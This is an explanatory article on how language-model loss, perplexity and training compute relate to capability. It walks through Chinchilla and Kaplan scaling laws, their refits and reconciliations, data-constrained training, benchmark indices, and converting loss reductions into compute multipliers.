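# Predicting capability gains from modest loss reductions and compute increases in language models

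## Loss, perplexity, compute and benchmarks

A language model is a computer program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible continuation of a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on models first trained to do this on trillions of words. The loss is the average error of the predictions. It falls slowly and quite regularly as developers put more computation into training, so they can often estimate a model's loss before building it. Most people care more about capability, meaning what the model will be able to do. Loss does not measure this directly, so forecasters try to predict capability from loss.

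Developers rarely publish their losses, but two of the largest did so at the end of 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave figures going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with a curve for Anthropic's own models. Both were discussing whether developers could use loss to agree on limits to the pace of AI development, which depends on how much a given loss reveals about ability.

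### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are short pieces produced by a separate program called the tokenizer. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

Take the sentence "The kettle boiled over", with each word as one token. After "The", a model might give "kettle" a probability of 0.02, since thousands of other words could follow. After "The kettle" it might give "boiled" 0.25, and after "The kettle boiled" it might give "over" 0.5. To get the loss, take the natural logarithm of each probability, drop the minus sign, and average:

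(3.91 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3 = 2.00 nats per token

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. A token adds nothing to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 1, and a lot if the model gave it a probability near 0. Researchers also call this average the cross-entropy loss or the log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, works through the same calculation and points out that it measures prediction, not whether the model can solve a task.

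Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. For the kettle sentence it is e^2.00, or about 7.4, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing evenly among 7.4 tokens. One divided by the perplexity is 0.136, the geometric mean of the three probabilities (the cube root of their product). Their ordinary average is much higher, at 0.257, because a single bad prediction lowers the geometric mean more.

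The same conversion makes published losses easier to interpret. Pachocki's figures include about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

| Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

"Typical" here means the geometric mean. This differs from the share of tokens the model's top guess gets right, which the loss alone does not determine. A fall of 0.1 nat in loss multiplies the typical probability by e^0.1, an increase of about 10.5%, whatever the starting loss.

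Loss also determines how small a file the model can compress text into. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, defines the surprisal of a token as the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, which is the minimum number of bits needed to store the token so that anyone with the same model can recover it. Cross-entropy loss is the average surprisal per token, so a thousand tokens compress to about 179 bytes at a loss of 0.99 nats and about 137 bytes at 0.76 nats. This is why Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor.

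A model can have a very high loss and still be capable. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never outputs the letter Z, because it gives Z a probability of zero, has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could be arbitrarily capable at everything else.

### When two losses are comparable

A model's loss depends on the text it is tested on. Computer code repeats itself and follows strict rules, so a model will usually have a lower loss on code than on poetry. Models therefore need to be compared on the same text. That text also has to be held out, meaning absent from the training data, since a model can do well on a passage it has partly memorised. OpenAI broadly met these conditions. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the AI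 evaluation organisation METR, the company measured 13 models on one fixed held-out dataset from its own codebase. Anthropic used different data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

Loss per token can be misleading when models use different tokenizers. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte text (roughly 1,000 letters of English) into 250 tokens and another cuts it into 200. A model using the first has a loss of 1.0 nat per token, and a model using the second has a loss of 1.2. The second model's loss per token is higher because its tokens are longer and each one is harder to guess. But its total loss over the text is 240 nats, compared with 250 for the first model, so it predicted the text better.

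Dividing by bytes in place of tokens removes the difference:

bits per byte = (loss in nats per token / 0.693) × (number of tokens / number of bytes)

This gives 0.361 bits per byte for the first model and 0.346 for the second, which puts them in the right order. The correction matters in practice. One concern about OpenAI's curve, discussed in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), is that it may not account for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Ivanov normalised for tokenizers when he compared 19 models from different developers.

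Bits per byte still depend on the choice of text. Ivanov computed perplexity on three mixtures (web text, code and miscellaneous material) and found that the three sets of results correlated strongly. Results on individual datasets within the mixtures sometimes agreed less well. A broad sample of text is therefore a safer basis for ranking models than any single source.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

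Three quantities describe the size of a training run. Parameters, written N, are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training tokens, written D, are the tokens it trains on. Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations the run takes, and for a standard dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, it is about

C = 6 × N × D

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per training token. Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^22 operations.

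More compute lowers the loss, but only towards a limit called the irreducible loss, written E. This limit exists because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model can reliably predict which token follows "My sister's name is" without further information. The loss above E is the reducible loss, which scaling can lower. Researchers can't measure E directly, so they estimate it by fitting a curve to the losses of many models and finding the level towards which the curve flattens.

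The fitted curve is usually a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes loss as falling in this way with parameters, with data and with compute. For compute, the formula is

L − E = k × C^(−α)

where L is the loss and k and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Taking logarithms of both sides turns this into log(L − E) = log k − α log C, which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. The invented numbers below show the pattern, with E set at 0.50 and each tenfold increase in compute removing a fifth of the reducible loss.

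| Compute | log₁₀ of compute | Reducible loss | log₁₀ of reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 22 | 0.400 | −0.398 | 0.900 |
| 10^23 | 23 | 0.320 | −0.495 | 0.820 |
| 10^24 | 24 | 0.256 | −0.592 | 0.756 |
| 10^25 | 25 | 0.205 | −0.689 | 0.705 |

From each row to the next, the logarithm of compute rises by one and the logarithm of reducible loss falls by 0.097, so the points lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes. Total loss does not follow a straight line because it includes the constant E, and it falls by smaller amounts each time, first 0.080, then 0.064, then 0.051. Halving the reducible loss in this example would take about 1,300 times as much compute. Any forecast for a larger model therefore depends on α and E, and a small error in either causes a larger forecast error the further the line extends beyond the data.

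### From base model to finished system

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers then apply post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how GPT-4 learned to predict the next token in a document before post-training improved its factual accuracy. Post-training has since grown in importance and now relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Kaplan lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills models learn at this stage, and he notes that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it.

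A trained model can also use more or less computation on each answer. It may write out a long chain of reasoning first, or produce many independent solutions to the same problem, which *Scaling Laws* describes as one of the simplest methods. This computation happens when people use the model, and C does not include it.

### Benchmark scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right. Scores have a floor, such as the 25% that random guessing earns on a multiple-choice test with four options. The ceiling is 100%, or lower if some of the official answers are wrong.

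A benchmark does little to distinguish between models when their scores are near 0% or 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) notes that the first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is a much better model. Two strong recent models would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older and easier test. A single benchmark can therefore show progress only during the few years, or months, when models' scores are between these extremes.

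Ho and colleagues dealt with this by putting many benchmarks on one scale, and the research organisation Epoch AI maintains the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The letters have new meanings here. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, where the expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty and the slope sets how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model whose ECI rises from 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, the same rise should take it from 39% to 59%.

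A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once from the scores alone. It works because the benchmarks overlap. If some middling models took both an old, easy test and a new, hard one, their scores on the two show how much harder the new test is. Weak models that took only the old test can then be compared with strong models that took only the new one. The fit covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, and leaves out any model with fewer than four scores. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that guessing counts as zero and, where it knows the rate of wrong official answers, so that the best achievable score counts as one. For example, a raw 40% on a four-option test becomes 20%.

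Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (2025), and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI reported that, when the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a set success rate.

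The index assumes that one number can sum up a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true. They found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which inflates the estimate. Epoch AI takes each model's best result across settings such as thinking effort, so an ECI score describes the finished system, including post-training and thinking time, rather than the base model whose loss appears in a scaling law.

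### The chain of the forecast

Forecasting capability therefore takes several steps. Parameters, training tokens and the compute they require give a predicted loss, which gives an estimate of what the base model can do. Post-training and thinking time then add to that ability, and benchmarks measure the combined result.

Predicting loss from compute is the most reliable step. Loss predicts a base model's average ability over many tasks better than its performance on any one benchmark. The gains from post-training and thinking time are the hardest to predict, because the loss contains no information about either, and two developers with equally good base models may put very different amounts of work into both.

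## Predicting loss from parameters and training tokens

Developers forecast a planned model's loss by training many small models, fitting a formula to their losses, and putting the planned model's parameters and training tokens into the formula. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) did this with models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss followed a power law in whichever resource was scarce. It was proportional to N^−0.076 when parameters (N) were the limit, to D^−0.095 when training tokens (D) were, and to C^−0.050 when compute (C) was the limit and was allocated well. When parameters were the limit, doubling them cut the loss by about 5%.

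Their results also implied how to divide extra compute between model size and training data. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. A developer with a thousand times as much compute should therefore make the model about 155 times as large but train it on only 6.5 times as much text.

### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that the leading models were much too large for the compute used to train them. Most of those models had between 137 billion and 530 billion parameters and were trained on about 300 billion tokens. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate how best to split compute between model size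 and training tokens.

One method used training curves. The team trained each size of model for four different lengths, then looked up which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Another method held compute fixed. The team chose nine budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and plotted loss against size. The points form a valley, because a very small model can't learn all the patterns in its text and a very large one uses up the compute before it has seen enough text. A parabola through the points gives the best size. The last method was to fit a single formula to all the final losses:

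L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss. The parameter term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the token term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from having a limited amount of text.

According to the three methods, the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. For the compute DeepMind had used to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, the estimated best size was between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

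### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters and normally falls during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long learning-rate schedule for every model, so short runs stopped while the rate was still high. This made training on less text look worse than it was.

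*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) found a larger cause in how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Pearce and Song estimate that embeddings make up about half of a model with 10 million other parameters, but under 5% of one with a billion. So as models grow, the count without embeddings rises proportionally faster than the full count, which makes Kaplan and colleagues' exponent too high.

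To check this, Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula to generate losses for 20 imaginary models across Kaplan's range of sizes, leaving embeddings out of the parameter counts as Kaplan had. The exponent came out at 0.74, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five real models with fewer than 5 million parameters each, and got an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, approached the question by experiment. They reproduced Kaplan's setup and then corrected it one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs in all. These are their results on one web dataset:

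| Setup | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute used by the model's final layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the batch size and learning rate for each model size | 0.50 |

The first figure is above 0.73 because Kaplan's team had adjusted their published exponent for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. Kaplan's warm-up, the opening stretch of a run in which the learning rate rises from zero, was so long that the smallest models reached their best stopping point before it ended. Hoffmann's team had attributed the difference in exponents to learning-rate schedules that weren't matched to each run, but matching them moved the exponent by only 0.03. Both the experiments and Pearce and Song's calculation indicate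 that incomplete counting was a main cause, and the experiments also indicate that Kaplan's small models trained under poor settings.

### The refit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted Chinchilla's formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using 240 data points they recovered from the image file of one of Hoffmann's charts, where colour showed the loss.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
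| Published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Refit | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

The published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla. The refit also gives about 20, so all three methods now agree. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. Hoffmann's team averaged the fitting error over the data points instead of summing it, and the smaller values made the fitting program stop too early. They also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the token term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

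The early stop also explains why the published uncertainty was so small. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the parameter exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs.

### Dividing a compute budget

The formula and the rule C = 6ND together determine the best split. Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves a reducible loss that depends only on N:

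A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In words, the split is right when 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). For Chinchilla's compute, the refit gives 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind used. The unrounded original constants give 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens.

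Substituting the best N into the parameter term makes it proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The best D gives the token term the same exponent, so the whole reducible loss follows one power law:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The exponent on compute is −0.15 with the published constants and −0.18 with the refit. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 30% with the published constants and 34% with the refit. Halving the reducible loss requires about 90 times the compute with the published constants and about 50 times with the refit.

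The fall in total loss is much smaller. Under the refit, Chinchilla has a total loss of 1.97 nats, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total by about 0.05, or less than 3%.

### Gopher, Chinchilla and GPT-3

The table shows the loss predicted for three models using the published constants, along with their scores on MMLU. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and guessing gives a score of 25%.

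| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Token term | Predicted loss | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 | 67.6% |

Most of Gopher's reducible loss comes from its shortage of training text. Doubling its tokens would lower the loss by about 0.04 nats, compared with about 0.01 for doubling its parameters, which would take the same compute. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, which raises its loss by 0.03 nats, but its extra text lowers it by 0.09. The net improvement is just under 0.06 nats at similar compute (5.9 × 10^23 operations for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher), or about 0.03 under the refit.

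Chinchilla also had a lower measured loss than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile, a large collection of test texts. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75, a difference in loss of 0.08 nats. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla may have seen more of the test text in training, because it was trained on over four times as much text. They also gave Chinchilla a better optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) and stored its parameters more precisely, so the split of compute between parameters and tokens can't account for all of the improvement.

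The formula is not useful for comparing GPT-3 with Gopher, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on different data. GPT-3's predicted loss is only 0.01 higher than Gopher's, yet it scored 16 points lower on MMLU. Chinchilla's predicted loss is lower than Gopher's by about six times that amount, but it scored less than eight points higher. The formula's constants come from models trained on MassiveText, DeepMind's own collection, and it has no term for what the text contains. It therefore gives the loss that a model of GPT-3's size would have reached with DeepMind's data and methods.

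*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* warned that its constants depended on the vocabulary and tokenizer, and *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that researchers normally fit such laws with the architecture and training data held constant. The best split of compute between parameters and training tokens can also change with the data. Hoffmann and colleagues got nearly the same exponents on a web dataset and on computer code, but Ardalani and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, found that the best number of tokens per parameter varied by orders of magnitude depending on how they treated the text. A fitted law is therefore useful for comparing models from one developer that share data and methods, but it is not a sound way to rank models from different developers.

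### When fresh text runs short

Chinchilla's formula assumes that a model sees every token once. A 1-trillion-parameter model would need about 20 trillion tokens, and good text is limited, so developers increasingly train for more than one pass, or epoch, through the same data. Repetition requires no new text, but it eventually causes overfitting, in which the model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text.

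Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure what repeated text is worth. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens. To include repetition in the formula, they replaced D with an effective number of tokens:

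D′ = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/15))]

where U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of epochs. Four epochs are worth 3.7 times the unique text and 16 epochs about 10.5 times. No amount of repetition can be worth more than 16 times.

Under this formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful. Real losses do rise after too many epochs, and they rise sooner for larger models. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore counted repeated tokens at full value and added a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is

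P × (R − 1) × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. The two laws lead to opposite advice. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended putting slightly more of any extra compute into epochs than into parameters, while Lovelace and colleagues found that beyond a certain budget it is better to train a larger model for fewer epochs.

Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the model that each law picked out for the same budget. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the results were:

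| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The gap between the first and last rows is 0.14 nats, more than twice Chinchilla's predicted lead over Gopher. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old runs because each law's prediction favored one model before anyone knew the result.

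*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) explains much of the conflict between earlier studies, finding that the increase in loss from repeating text depends on the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. With 20 unique tokens per parameter, training for four epochs raises the loss by about 0.003 bits per byte compared with training on fresh text. With one unique token per parameter, the increase is about 0.07. Larger models therefore tolerate fewer epochs if the amount of text is fixed, but not if the text grows with the model. In one series with fixed text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. The order of the text also matters, since repeating each block several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

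Changes to the training method can raise these limits. One is to increase weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the standard amount reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Another is to average the predictions of several models, which together are called an ensemble. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined ensembles with tuned weight decay on 200 million tokens, and estimated that the standard method would need about five times as much text to reach the same loss with unlimited compute. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), an ensemble of four models had a fitted loss about 0.15 nats below that of a single model. Developers can also reuse a scarce text 15 to 20 times if they blend it with plenty of general text, according to *Scaling Laws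 for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*.

The research group Q Labs has drawn the most radical conclusion. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, describe a law that keeps the overfitting penalty and subtracts a term for ensembling:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R−1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ − F/(N^ν U^ε R^ρ) × (1 − 1/M)^μ

Here M is the number of models in the ensemble, and the last term is zero when M is 1. They also increase weight decay as model size and the number of epochs grow. If weight decay is fixed, as in earlier laws, extra compute on a fixed dataset eventually raises the loss. When they adjusted it, they found that the loss kept falling and that the best way to use more compute was to increase model size, epochs and ensemble members together.

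For a dataset of 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 operations, their law gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's ratio, counting all models in the ensemble. That is more than 300 parameters per token, compared with Chinchilla's one parameter for every 20 tokens. This comparison fixes the dataset size, which limits a model at Chinchilla's ratio to 250 billion parameters. With unlimited text, 10^29 operations would train a model of about 29 trillion parameters at that ratio, and the gap would shrink to a factor of about 60.

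Q Labs' settings stayed within 0.01 nats of the best loss at 16 times the compute used for fitting, which is a good result. But some of the fits used only 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of 5 trillion. Lovelace's experiments also support using more parameters per token when text is scarce, though the factor of 7,000 is a long extrapolation and could be far off.

### Small models trained on extra tokens

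Developers also depart from 20 tokens per parameter for commercial reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. The ratio does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards, which grows with the number of parameters, so many developers train a smaller model on far more text.

The refitted formula predicts that a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's size, would reach Chinchilla's loss after training on 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 30% more compute, but running it would take half as much per token. At two operations per parameter per token, the savings would offset the extra training compute once the model had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for its users.

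The saving has a limit, because extra text can't reduce the parameter term. A model of 14 billion parameters would need about 137 trillion tokens and 20 times Chinchilla's compute to match Chinchilla's loss. With only Chinchilla's compute, it would train on 7 trillion tokens and its loss would be about 0.03 nats higher, roughly the same as that of Gopher, which is 20 times larger. Total compute alone is therefore a poor guide to the loss of a model built to be cheap to run, and a forecaster needs to know N and D separately.

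### Mixture-of-experts models

Unlike a dense model, a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many separate blocks of parameters, called experts. The number of parameters active on any one token is therefore smaller than the total. Compute depends on the active number, so C is about 6 × active parameters × D.

Neither the total nor the active parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model fits Chinchilla's formula well. For a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, the refit's parameter term is 0.04 if N counts all parameters and 0.10 if it counts only the active ones. That difference is about twice the refit's predicted loss gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. The real loss should fall between the two predictions, since the idle experts still store something useful.

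It is better to fit a law that includes the number of experts as an input. Hoffmann and colleagues describe an early attempt by Clark and colleagues (2022), who found that extra experts helped less as models grew. But Clark's team trained every model on the same number of tokens, which may have understated the benefit. A forecaster who knows only the total size of a mixture-of-experts model can't calculate its training compute or predict its loss.

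### How loss forecasts go wrong

Poor tuning of small models is easy to miss because the fitted line can still look excellent. Porian and colleagues found that correcting the warm-up, batch size and learning rate lowered the loss considerably for small models but hardly at all for large ones. Without those corrections, the small models' losses are too high, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast for a large model too optimistic. When they reproduced Kaplan's flawed setup, the power law still fitted almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999.

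Losses taken from the middle of a run cause a similar problem. A model halfway through a long schedule still has a high learning rate, so its loss is higher than that of a model whose schedule ends there. Hoffmann and colleagues found clearly worse performance when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. Porian's team found that this mismatch has little effect on the best split of compute between parameters and tokens, but it does change the loss, which is what a forecaster wants to predict.

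Leaving out E, the irreducible loss, makes long-range forecasts implausibly low. Kaplan's law for compute has no such term, though it works well over the range his team studied. Starting from Chinchilla's refitted loss of 1.97, an exponent of −0.050 would give 1.40 after a thousandfold increase in compute, far below the refit's floor of 1.82. The refit, which includes the floor, gives 1.86.

The loss floor, E, is uncertain because a lower E with slower improvement can fit the same small models about as well as a higher E with faster improvement. Predictions from the original unrounded constants and from the refit differ by about 0.05 nats for Chinchilla and about 0.09 for the best model with a thousand times Chinchilla's compute. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of E at 0.03, which is as large as the gap the refit predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla. Forecasts of the difference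 in loss between two models are more reliable than forecasts of either loss, because any error in E cancels out.

The shape of the formula may also be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their best losses curved slightly on logarithmic axes, so fits to the smallest, middle and largest runs led to different projections. Czech and colleagues, cited in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), have also questioned the parabolas in Hoffmann's fixed-compute method. In Chinchilla's formula, more text helps a small model as much as a large one, whereas in Kaplan's combined law the benefit depends on model size. *Skaling* (2026) tested a formula that includes such a dependence. On one collection of runs, its error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of Chinchilla's when the fit used only part of the data, but barely smaller when the fit used all of it.

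More than one formula can therefore fit the runs a developer already has and still predict different losses for the next model. The usual check is to leave the largest runs out of the fit and see how well the formula predicts their loss. This works best when the gap between the fitted and held-out runs is as large as the gap to the planned model, but nobody can afford such a test for the biggest training runs.

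## Expressing a loss reduction as a compute multiplier

Scaling can lower only the reducible loss, so a fall in loss should be compared with that rather than with the total. A fall from 2.00 to 1.95 nats is only 2.5% of the total loss. If the irreducible loss, E, is 1.69, as in Chinchilla's published formula, the reducible loss falls from 0.31 to 0.26, or by 16%. If E is 1.82, as in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, it falls from 0.18 to 0.13, or by 27%. The practical way to judge the size of the fall is to estimate how much more compute the same training method would have needed to produce it.

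### From loss to compute

For two models trained by the same method on the same data, each with the best split of compute, the power law for reducible loss gives

L₁ − E = k × C₁^(−αβ/(α+β))

L₂ − E = k × C₂^(−αβ/(α+β))

Dividing the first equation by the second removes k. Raising both sides to the power (α+β)/(αβ) then gives the ratio of compute:

C₂/C₁ = [(L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E)]^((α+β)/(αβ))

In words, divide the old reducible loss by the new one and raise the result to a power of about six. For the fall from 2.00 to 1.95, the calculation is:

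| | Published constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Old reducible loss | 0.310 | 0.183 |
| New reducible loss | 0.260 | 0.133 |
| Old divided by new | 1.19 | 1.38 |
| Power, (α+β)/(αβ) | 6.51 | 5.61 |
| Equivalent increase in compute | 3.1 times | 6.0 times |

The disagreement comes entirely from E, the irreducible loss. The refit has the smaller power, which would give a multiplier of only 2.7 if E stayed at 1.69. Kaplan's older compute law has no irreducible loss and gives a multiplier of 1.7.

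Even within the refit, E is too uncertain to give a precise compute multiplier. Moving E up or down by its standard error of 0.03, with the other constants held fixed, gives multipliers from 4.5 to 9. Refitting the other constants for each value of E would narrow that range somewhat.

A forecaster also can't use an E estimated from someone else's data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier estimates for web text that range from 1.68 to 2.01. If E were 2.01, no model could reach a loss of 1.95.

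The same absolute fall is worth more compute the closer a model already is to the irreducible loss. This table converts a fall of 0.05 nats from five starting points:

| Fall in loss | Published constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.50 to 2.45 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 2.20 to 2.15 | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| 2.00 to 1.95 | 3.1 times | 6.0 times |
| 1.95 to 1.90 | 4.0 times | 14 times |
| 1.90 to 1.85 | 5.9 times | 180 times |

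The choice of constants hardly affects the compute multiplier when the loss is far above the floor, E, but near the floor the two fits differ by a factor of 30. The conversion is then not much use unless the developer has estimated E from large runs on the same text.

The formula also assumes the best split between parameters and tokens. For a small model trained on a lot of extra text, it gives the compute that a run with the best split would have needed to reach the same loss, which is less than the model actually used.

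### Compute multipliers and effective compute

Developers use the same conversion to compare training methods. A compute multiplier is how many times more compute an older method would need to match a newer one. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei gives the example of a multiplier of 2, which reduces the cost of a result from $10 million to $5 million. He writes that leading developers regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes find ones of about 2, and very occasionally find one of about 10.

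Effective compute is training compute times the multiplier. A run of 10^24 operations with a multiplier of 3 has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24, measured in operations of the older method.

To measure a multiplier, researchers train models of different sizes with the older method and fit a curve of loss against training compute. They then train a model with the newer method, measure its loss on the same held-out text, and use the curve to find how much compute the older method would need to reach that loss. The multiplier is that amount divided by the compute used to train the newer model.

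Suppose Chinchilla's published formula describes the older method. Gundlach and colleagues rearrange it to give compute from loss:

compute = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5

With 1.1 × 10^23 operations, the older method reaches a loss of 2.00. If a newer method reaches 1.95 with the same compute, the older one would have needed 3.4 × 10^23 operations to match it, according to the formula, so the multiplier is about 3.1.

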